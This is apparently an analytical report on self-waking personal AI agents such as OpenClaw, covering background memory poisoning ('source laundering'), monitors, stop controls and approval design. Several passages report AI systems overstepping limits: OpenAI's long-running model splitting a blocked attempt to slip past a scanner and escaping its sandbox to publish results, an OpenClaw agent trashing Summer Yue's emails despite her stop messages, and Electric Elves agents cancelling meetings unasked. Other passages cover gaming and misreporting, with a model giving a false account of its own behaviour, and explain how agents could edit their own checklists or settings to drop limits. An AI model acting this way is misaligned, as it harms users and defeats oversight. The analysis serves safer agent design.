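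The experiment did not include agents that read the same post at a user's request, so it is hard to tell how much the heartbeat contributed. The agents might have been misled just as easily in an ordinary chat. Zhang and colleagues argue that the heartbeat makes matters worse because a user who requests a search is likely to see the source and can reject it, whereas a claim absorbed in the background later looks like the agent's own knowledge. They call this "source laundering". The argument is sensible, but testing it would require people, and all the participants in this study were programs.

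The study also used only one small model from 2025 and an imitation of one website, and the researchers checked only a sample of the automatic judgments by hand. A stronger model might notice more false claims, but a user who trusts it more might check its advice less.

### What OpenClaw has changed since

Zhang and colleagues tested the version of 24 January 2026. In February, OpenClaw's *fix(heartbeat): prune transcript for HEARTBEAT_OK turns* proposed a fix for a related fault, in which quiet heartbeats cluttered the session with empty exchanges. The fix measured the length of the transcript file before each heartbeat and cut the file back to that length if the model had nothing to report.

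Cutting the transcript kept quiet runs out of the model's later input, but it also destroyed the record of what had happened in them. The code cut nothing else, so if the model had saved a note during a run, the note would have stayed in memory and the user would have had no way to trace where it came from.

By April the developers had changed the approach. A test in OpenClaw (2026) fails if a heartbeat makes the transcript file shorter. Quiet turns now stay in the file, and the program filters them out when it assembles the model's input. This is a clear improvement because the user can inspect a run even after it stops influencing the model. The comment in the test mentions only the acknowledgements, so it's unclear whether the filter also removes everything the model read during the same run.

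The filter applies only to heartbeats with nothing to report. Zhang and colleagues say the wider risk remains as long as background runs share a session with the user's conversation, and that was still the default in October. OpenClaw now also shows the model its latest unreported finding when the user next writes, so a wrong finding could reach the model this way too, without the user seeing it.

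### Separate sessions and read-only runs

Zhang and colleagues suggest several remedies, including separate sessions for heartbeats, but tested none of them. OpenClaw already offers separate sessions as an option. If each heartbeat runs in a fresh session, a newsletter the assistant reads at 03:00 is not in the conversation when the user talks to it at breakfast.

Long-term memory can still connect the two. If the model saves the newsletter's claim in a file that every session reads, the claim will reach Friday's conversation. A separate session also lacks the conversation's context and splits the record across transcripts. The Telegram messages that augmentedthinker couldn't find in the main transcript had come from separate heartbeat sessions.

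Another remedy is to restrict what a background run may do. OpenAI, for example, gives its dots read-only tools for unprompted research. This prevents the most immediate harm, such as an email to the wrong landlord. But dots can still save private notes, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, agents only needed to be able to read and save for a false claim to last.

A stricter developer could also prevent background runs from writing to memory. The model would have to tell the user about a finding at once or lose it. If it learned at 3:00 a.m. that the user's 9:00 train was cancelled, it could not leave a note for the 7:00 run, so it would have to wake her or rely on the later run to find the same news. A compromise would be to keep background notes in a separate store that later background runs can read, and add them to the user's conversation only after she or some check approves them.

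The restrictions also depend on the code that enforces them being correct. OSV's *CVE-2026-43578* (2026) describes a flaw in some OpenClaw versions before 2026.4.10. The code that lowers a heartbeat's privileges missed one kind of event, so a run could have more privileges than the developers intended.

### Where each memory came from

To address source laundering, a program could attach a source to everything the model saves, such as "from a newsletter, read by the heartbeat at 03:00 on Tuesday, not seen by the user". When the savings account comes up on Friday, the model could mention the newsletter, and the user could decide how much to trust it.

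The label doesn't show whether the claim is true, and the model may ignore it. The agents with web search could also have checked the false claims, but they mostly gave the same bad advice. Labels can also disappear when a program merges notes. If the model combines the newsletter and two messages from the user into a single entry about her savings, no one label describes the whole entry, so the program would have to keep all three labels.

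Enforcing this in code would be more reliable. The program could stop the model from using a note with an outside source for a payment, a software installation or financial advice unless the answer shows the source. This is similar to the stronger checks Zhang and colleagues propose for sensitive tasks. It would also need far less of the user's attention than a log, because she would see a source only when it affected something she had asked about. Its weakness is that someone has to decide which tasks are sensitive, and the program has to recognise them and trace which notes an answer relied on.

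### Accounts that the model gives of itself

An assistant could send one weekly summary instead of a message after every check, for example "I checked your inbox 336 times, flagged ten emails and saved three notes". Most users would probably read it, at least for the first few weeks.

The same model selects what goes into Sunday's summary, so if it rated the newsletter unimportant on Tuesday, it will probably leave it out for the same reason. If it treated the false claim as true, it may report the claim as a useful finding. Models also give wrong accounts of their own behaviour, as Anthropic's shopkeeping agent did when it blamed an April Fool's joke.

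Some of this is avoidable if code writes the parts that need no judgment. A program can count runs, tool actions and saved notes, and print the full text of each note with its source. The model can then add a paragraph on what it considers important. If the model writes that the week was quiet while the count shows 40 web pages and 12 new notes, the user has a reason to look further. OpenClaw's ledger already has enough information for the counts, but not the text of the notes.

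Users could also read the model's reasoning, the text that some models generate before their answer. In July 2026, OpenClaw had a setting, off by default, that delivered this text as a separate message. Its documentation recommended the setting to people who wanted to know why the agent decided to message them, but warned that it could reveal more internal detail than they wanted, especially in group chats. The October documentation no longer lists the setting and describes reasoning as internal.

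An assistant's reasoning is most helpful when a message puzzles the user, but she already knows about that run. If the assistant also sent its reasoning for quiet runs, she would get up to 48 messages a day, each longer than an ordinary alert. Even then, the reasoning might not reveal a false belief. On Friday, it could include "this account is fully insured, so it suits her", and a user who didn't know about the newsletter would find nothing wrong.

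### Automated review of whole sequences

If no person will read 336 transcripts, another model could read them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes such a system. OpenAI had given some employees access to one of its models, which could work on a problem for very long periods. The company paused access after the model did things that earlier tests had not caught.

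Many safeguards check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user about sensitive ones. OpenAI found that this was not enough for a model that kept trying. In one case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to get at other systems' private solutions, and the model rearranged the attempt so that no single piece would trigger the scanner. In another, the model had instructions to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, but it followed a conflicting instruction from the task's materials. It spent about an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and published the results on a public website.

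OpenAI's new monitor reads the whole sequence of actions and checks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety limit. It can pause the work and alert the user, who reviews what happened and decides whether to continue. The company also made it easier for users to see what the model had done, and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, after finding that models tended to lose track of them during long tasks.

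OpenAI tested the monitor by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that everything they missed was of low severity, but it gives no counts. The comparison is loose because the model didn't necessarily do the same thing the second time. OpenAI also assigned the severity ratings itself. One missed command would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop, and it did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

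OpenAI's monitor, which follows one long session, is promising for long tasks, but a heartbeat assistant's work is split across separate runs. The assistant may read a newsletter on Tuesday, save a note when the user asks on Wednesday, and give bad advice on Friday in a new session. A monitor that reviewed each run separately would find nothing unusual in any of them. To catch the problem, it would have to follow the note from one session to the next, which is another reason to record where memories come from.

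The monitor looks for failures like that of OpenAI's model, which worked around restrictions. A reviewer can recognise this by comparing the model's actions with the rules, but an agent that wrongly relies on a newsletter hasn't broken any rule. To catch that error, the reviewing model would have to detect that the claim was false or that the source was too weak to support the advice, and the same text could mislead it too.

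Even a good monitor would raise mostly false alarms if serious failures were rare, as a heartbeat does when real needs are rare. An assistant that runs 48 times a day completes 17,520 runs a year. Suppose one of them goes seriously wrong, and the monitor catches such a run 90% of the time but also flags 1% of the others. It would pause the assistant needlessly about 175 times a year, or three or four times a week, and fewer than one alert in 190 would be warranted. OpenAI describes the first version of its safeguards as deliberately conservative and says it has since adjusted them to interrupt people less.

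A false alarm also does more harm when the user isn't watching. An employee using a long-running model at work can look at the alert and let the model continue. If the monitor pauses a heartbeat assistant at 03:00, either the alert wakes the user or the assistant stays paused until morning and she may miss an email about her 05:00 train.

### The price of reporting every run

OpenClaw has a setting that sends the user an acknowledgement after each heartbeat with nothing to report. If heartbeats ran every half hour and ten of them in a week produced real alerts, the user would also get 326 acknowledgements that week. Glancing at each for five seconds would take about 27 minutes in total, and she might start to ignore the real alerts too.

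She would learn very little from these acknowledgements. Each one shows that a run took place and that the model found nothing to report, but not what the model read or saved. The one sent on the night of the newsletter would have looked exactly like the other 325. The main use of acknowledgements is to show that the heartbeat is still working, and one line a day would do that just as well.

A report interrupts the user only when it is delivered, so a developer can keep a full record without sending all of it. OpenClaw can allow acknowledgements in one messaging app and not in others, so a user could send them to a muted channel and check it when she has a question. Like any log, this helps only if she remembers to look.

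An assistant that already sends a morning briefing, like Claude Duet, could add a line written by code, such as "48 checks since yesterday, 6 web pages opened, 1 note saved from a newsletter". The user could read it in a few seconds, without an extra notification, and tap it to see the full note. In the savings example, this would have given the user a chance to notice the newsletter's claim on Wednesday. The source label would have given her a second chance on Friday, when she was about to act on the claim.

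Neither would help if a background run sent an email or spent money, because the action would be complete before she read the morning line. Only a limit or an approval before the action would prevent the harm.

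## Stopping an agent that wakes itself

A user who notices that her assistant is doing something wrong will probably tell it to stop. Suppose it has been moving her old emails to the trash, and a job that it started on her computer is still renaming her photos. "Stop" could then mean four things:

- end the current run, so that the model takes no further steps;
- cancel future wake-ups, so that the model doesn't start again in half an hour;
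- cancel work that the model has handed to other processes, such as the photo job;
- undo what has already happened, for example by moving the emails back.

A reactive assistant has no future wake-ups, so ending its run is usually enough to stop it. An agent that wakes itself may need a separate command for each of the four.

### What OpenClaw's controls stop

A user can end an OpenClaw run by sending "stop" as a message on its own. OpenClaw's *FAQ* lists 20 English phrases that work, including "abort" and "please stop". The program recognises the phrase and aborts the run itself, so stopping doesn't depend on how the model responds.

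For background processes, however, the FAQ tells users to ask the agent to run a "kill" command, so users rely on the model that started the process to stop it.

The two controls that switch off the heartbeat are a "disable" command and an interval of zero minutes. Both act on the timer, so a run that has already started would presumably finish. The run timeout aborts a long run, but the next heartbeat still fires as usual.

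| Control | Current run | Future wake-ups | Work in other processes | Past actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending "stop" | Ends | Continue | Continues | Remain |
| Disabling the heartbeat or setting its interval to zero | Probably continues | Heartbeats end, but other scheduled tasks probably continue | Continues | Remain |
| Run timeout | Ends at the time limit | Continue | Continues | Remain |
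| Killing a background process | Continues | Continue | That process ends | Remain |
| Shutting down the gateway | Ends | None until the gateway restarts | May continue | Remain |

A user who wants to stop an agent can easily overlook its scheduled tasks. OpenClaw's *cron vs heartbeat* gives the example of a briefing that runs at seven every morning in its own session. The heartbeat controls don't mention such tasks, so the briefing should still arrive after the user disables the heartbeat. A reminder in the same guide posts an event to the main session and wakes the model there, so it may depend on the heartbeat. The user could test this by scheduling a harmless reminder and then disabling the heartbeat. The October version turned timed checks into separate scheduled tasks, so the user may also have to switch off each of those.

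Shutting down the gateway stops all of these timers at once. Ampere's *Cron Jobs & Heartbeats* explains that scheduled tasks fire only while the gateway is running, but that OpenClaw saves them in a database. The tasks can therefore start again when the gateway restarts.

The command names add to the confusion. The technical guide site All Things How warns that people mix up "/stop", typed in a chat to end the agent's current session, with "openclaw gateway stop", typed at the computer to shut down the gateway. OpenClaw also ignores "/stop" from anyone who isn't on its list of permitted senders, so a user who borrows a friend's phone might not be able to stop her own agent. In Hermes, "/stop" kills all background processes, according to Nous Research's *Slash Commands Reference*, and a different command pauses or removes the heartbeat.

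None of these controls undoes what the agent has already done. The user can't take back a message that the landlord has already read. She can easily move emails out of the trash if the provider still has them, but archived emails are harder to sort out because they may be mixed with thousands that she archived herself. To reverse the agent's work, she needs a record of which emails it moved.

### Why closing the chat is not enough

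Closing the chat normally stops a reactive assistant because it runs only when the user sends a message. With OpenClaw, the messaging app on the user's phone only displays the conversation. The timer runs in the gateway on the user's computer, so closing or deleting the app doesn't stop the next heartbeat.

In February 2026, Anthropic's desktop agent Cowork ran scheduled tasks only while the computer was awake and the app was open, according to an announcement that Willison (2026) quotes. If a task came due while the app was closed, Cowork ran it when the user next opened the app, so closing the app only postponed the task.

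Hermes clears a heartbeat when the user resets or leaves its conversation in a messaging app, and returning to the old conversation doesn't bring it back. If the user resets the conversation just as a heartbeat fires, Hermes checks again before it calls the model, so the old instruction can't carry over into the new conversation. Restarting the gateway is a poor way to stop a heartbeat, because it restores every active one. Nous Research designed it this way so that a crash doesn't end a heartbeat the user still wants.

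### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment researcher at Meta, posted screenshots of her OpenClaw agent clearing out her email while she told it to stop. The agent was running on a Mac mini, and she was messaging it from her phone. This is the best-documented case from 2026 of an owner who couldn't promptly stop a personal agent.

In the screenshots Willison (2026) describes, Yue asked the agent at 18:00 what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 18:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 18:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 18:03. The agent kept running commands, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini and killed all the processes on it. By then the agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, according to its own message in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*.

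Yue started this run with a request, not through the heartbeat. She asked the agent to look through the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the program replaces older parts of a long session with a shorter summary. Yue reported that her instruction to wait was lost during compaction.

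Her messages, by contrast, failed because OpenClaw didn't recognise her wording as a command to stop, so it treated them as ordinary messages for the model. Depending on its settings, it can pass such messages to the model during a run or hold them until the run ends. According to PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox*, other users pointed out that a plain "stop" would have aborted the run.

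In version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after Yue's post, OpenClaw's developers added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list and allowed punctuation at the end of a phrase (OpenClaw, 2026). "Stop don't do anything" is also on the list now. All three of Yue's orders would work today, but the phrase still has to be the whole message. "Stop, those are my tax emails!" would presumably go to the model.

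By the expected-value rule for messages, the program should stop even when it is fairly unlikely that the user meant it to, because an unnecessary stop usually wastes a few seconds, while Yue lost hundreds of emails after a missed one. Strict matching avoids aborting a run when the user writes "stop by the bakery", but it can miss real requests. The program could instead pause on any message that contains "stop" and ask whether to continue.

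OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, describes the agent as ignoring Yue's commands and a safety rule. Saying that it ignored the rule is misleading if the rule was no longer in the model's input. When Yue asked whether it remembered her instruction, the agent gave a similar account: "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." But her question had just repeated the instruction, so the answer is not evidence that the model still had it while trashing her emails.

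The same failure could have been worse if it had started during a heartbeat at 03:00, when Yue would probably have been asleep and unable to notice it within minutes. The default timeout would have ended the run after ten minutes, but the next heartbeat could have continued the work. Stopping the agent by message also requires a working connection, and one companion in Feng and colleagues' interviews had broken its own.

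### How instructions go missing

Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that Yue's instruction could be lost in compaction because it existed only in the chat. An instruction saved in a memory file would have survived. After the incident, the agent added a rule to a memory file, MEMORY.md, requiring it to show its plan and get approval before any bulk operation.

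An agent can also lose an instruction without compaction. If each heartbeat runs in a fresh session, its input won't include "don't touch my work email this week" unless something has saved that instruction. Sessions can also expire. OpenClaw counts idle time from the last real message, so heartbeats don't stop a session from expiring. If a user goes away for a few days, her assistant might keep running without the instructions she gave it before she left.

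Even a saved rule may not reach every run. OpenClaw has a cost-saving setting that leaves all the standard workspace files except HEARTBEAT.md out of heartbeat runs, so a rule saved in another file could be missing from them. Putting the rule in HEARTBEAT.md didn't fully solve this in July, because ordinary runs left that file out when the heartbeat was switched off by setting its interval to zero. A user who wrote "never delete email" in HEARTBEAT.md and then switched off the heartbeat to be safe would have removed the rule from her ordinary chats.

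An approval step in code would avoid these problems, because the program would prompt Yue before deleting anything, whether or not the model had her instruction. But it would work well only if she was there to answer.

### Asking a user who is away

Suppose the model needs the user's approval to send the landlord's form at 03:00. It can wait, give up, or act after a delay.

Waiting keeps the form from being submitted without approval, but it may hold up other work. For example, an open approval request prevents Cloudflare's sample agent from sending its daily digest. If the model abandons the request, the next heartbeat may trigger another one for the same form. A half-hourly heartbeat could produce 16 identical requests between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. unless the program records the first one. Submitting the form after a delay gets it in on time but treats the user's silence as consent.

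Hermes at least makes sure that the user can see the request, because it shows approval prompts and failures even during a heartbeat.

Researchers at the University of Southern California faced this choice in 2000 with Electric Elves, a system of office agents. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes the system, which gave each person in the research group an agent called Friday. Friday could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch. It tracked its user's location, but often couldn't determine whether she would make it to a meeting. She usually knew, but asking would interrupt her, and she might not answer.

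In the first version, Friday learned from its user's past choices both what to do and when to ask. If it had learned to ask, it waited indefinitely, and colleagues sat in the meeting room without any news. The researchers then added a time limit, so that Friday acted on its own if the user didn't answer within five minutes. This led to more serious errors:

- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
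- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, or about four hours in total.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give, also after a timeout.

The AI Incident Database files *Electric Elves* (2008), a later retrospective on the project, under a failure to maintain social norms. This description fits the 50 postponements especially well, because the Friday agent that made them was correctly applying a rule it had learned.

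### When to stop waiting

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed time limit with a calculation. Let Q_u be the value of the user's decision and Q_a the value of the agent's own. Let W(t) be the cost of having no decision until time t, p(t) the probability density of an answer at time t, and P(T) the probability of an answer by time T. If both values stay constant, the expected value of asking and then acting alone at time T is

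∫₀ᵀ p(t) × (Q_u − W(t)) dt + (1 − P(T)) × (Q_a − W(T)).

The integral covers the cases where the user answers in time, and the rest of the formula covers the cases where she doesn't. The agent compares the result with those of other strategies, such as acting at once or postponing the meeting to give her more time to answer.

The formula helps explain why five minutes was a bad limit. Users took an average of five minutes to answer at their desks but an hour on a handheld device. If the chance of an answer is the same at every moment, as the researchers assumed, users answer 63% of requests within five minutes at their desks but only 8% on a handheld. In the other 92% of handheld cases, Friday would have made a decision it had referred to its user.

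| Situation | Decide alone | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, active participant in her office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 |
| Small meeting, active participant away from the department | 14.8 | About −60 million | 31.4 |
| Large meeting, passive participant away from the department | 14.6 | About −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 |

The very large negative values come from an assumption that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so they don't measure real harm. How the options rank matters more. Asking first was much better for the small meetings, but made no difference for a large meeting in which the absent person would have said little.

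Scerri and colleagues also found that an agent should take a decision back from its user only if the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the difference in quality between the user's decision and its own. If that harm never starts growing faster and the user's chance of answering stays the same, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting indefinitely. Clearing out old email has no deadline, so an agent like Yue's should never treat silence as permission to delete. The landlord's form is due at five o'clock, so the agent might be justified in sending it shortly before then without an answer, if the user had agreed to this in advance.

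The deployed version planned ahead over 2,800 possible states for each meeting, and could not postpone a meeting more than three times. Users could also forbid specific actions. Some prohibited their Friday agent from moving meetings to lunchtime, and a user could prevent it from acting alone in the last five minutes before a meeting. The planning program had to follow these rules.

Ten people used Electric Elves between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were postponed or cancelled, and the agent usually made at least half of these changes by itself. Scerri and colleagues report that the new version never repeated any of the four errors. Its remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early. But some people started arriving early for meetings in case their agent decided they were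 late.

This is encouraging, but the users included the system's own designers, and there was no comparison group. Friday also made only a few kinds of decision, and the researchers could estimate the downsides of each by hand. A heartbeat assistant would need estimates for almost anything it might find in an inbox, and language models are poor at estimating the probabilities involved.

The calculation can also favour acting alone even when the agent's judgment is bad. As the researchers raised the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, Friday at first asked more often, but then less often, because the penalty for waiting for an answer had become too high. A developer who copied the method would therefore still need to prohibit outright actions such as deleting email or sending money.

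### When there are too many requests

Asking for approval protects the user only if she reads the request. Suppose an assistant wakes 48 times a day and asks for approval in 12 of those runs. If one request in 500 is harmful, she sees a harmful one about every six weeks, after hundreds of harmless ones, and by then she may be approving requests without reading them.

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced an "auto mode" for Claude Code, its coding agent, that asks users for approval less often. Another program checks each action before it runs, allowing those that look safe and blocking risky ones. When an action is blocked, Claude tries a different approach. The user gets a request only when something seems seriously wrong. In *Claude Code, Cowork and Codex #6*, the AI blogger thezvi, an experienced user, sarcastically predicts that some people will approve even these requests automatically.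 A company could test this prediction by recording how long people take to answer and how often they approve an obviously bad request.

Auto mode suits unattended runs because most of the work can continue without an answer from the user. But "a different approach" could mean a safer way to do the task or a way around the block. OpenAI's long-running model took the second route when it rearranged an attempt that a scanner had stopped. Anthropic says auto mode reduces risk but doesn't eliminate it, and recommends using it in an isolated environment.

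Users can also reduce the number of requests themselves. In February, OpenClaw let them answer a request to run a command with "allow-once", "allow-always" or "deny", according to its *slash commands* documentation. A user tired of answering may choose "allow-always" at noon, while watching, and forget that the permission presumably also applies at 03:00. A separate list of permissions for background runs would avoid this.

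### Limits that the agent can edit

A checklist can contain limits as well as tasks. For example, it might tell the model to look for urgent email and never to reply to the landlord without asking. Yue lost her instruction from one session, but if an OpenClaw model rewrites the checklist during a heartbeat and drops the rule about the landlord, every later heartbeat will run without it until someone notices.

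Letting the agent edit its checklist is useful because a user can write "add a daily calendar check" in a chat more easily than she can find and change the checklist herself. In July, OpenClaw's documentation also suggested a line that users could add to their prompt: "If the checklist becomes stale, update HEARTBEAT.md with a better one." With this line, the model decides what counts as stale, and the user may never see the new version. Even if she approved the old checklist, she may know little about what the agent is doing now.

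The rule that Yue's agent wrote in MEMORY.md has the same weakness. It would survive compaction, but a model that can add a rule to a file can usually delete it too, so the rule is still an instructed limit.

Schedules are even harder to control. If an agent can create scheduled tasks, disabling the heartbeat at noon won't cancel a task the agent set last week for six o'clock. During the six o'clock run, the agent could set another. To cancel all future wake-ups, the user needs a list of every timer, including those the agent created, and a way to stop the agent from adding more.

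Putting a limit in the program's settings helps only if the agent can't change them. OpenClaw keeps its heartbeat interval, active hours and timeout in its configuration, and a single typed command turns the heartbeat back on. The February version also had a chat command for changing settings, which was off by default and which only the owner could use. But an agent that can run any command on the same computer could edit the configuration file directly, unless something else blocks it.

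A user can close this gap by running the agent under a separate computer account that can't write to the configuration file or control the gateway. The program can also treat edits differently depending on their effect, for example by letting the agent lengthen the interval from 30 minutes to an hour but requiring the user's approval to shorten it. Code can't tell whether a new paragraph in the checklist is stricter than the old one, so the program would have to keep the previous version and show the user the changes before they take effect.

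Limits on the most harmful actions may work best outside the agent's computer. If Yue had let her agent read her email but not move or delete it, the email service would have blocked every deletion, whatever the agent's session, checklist or settings contained. The agent could still have suggested what to delete, which was all she had asked for.
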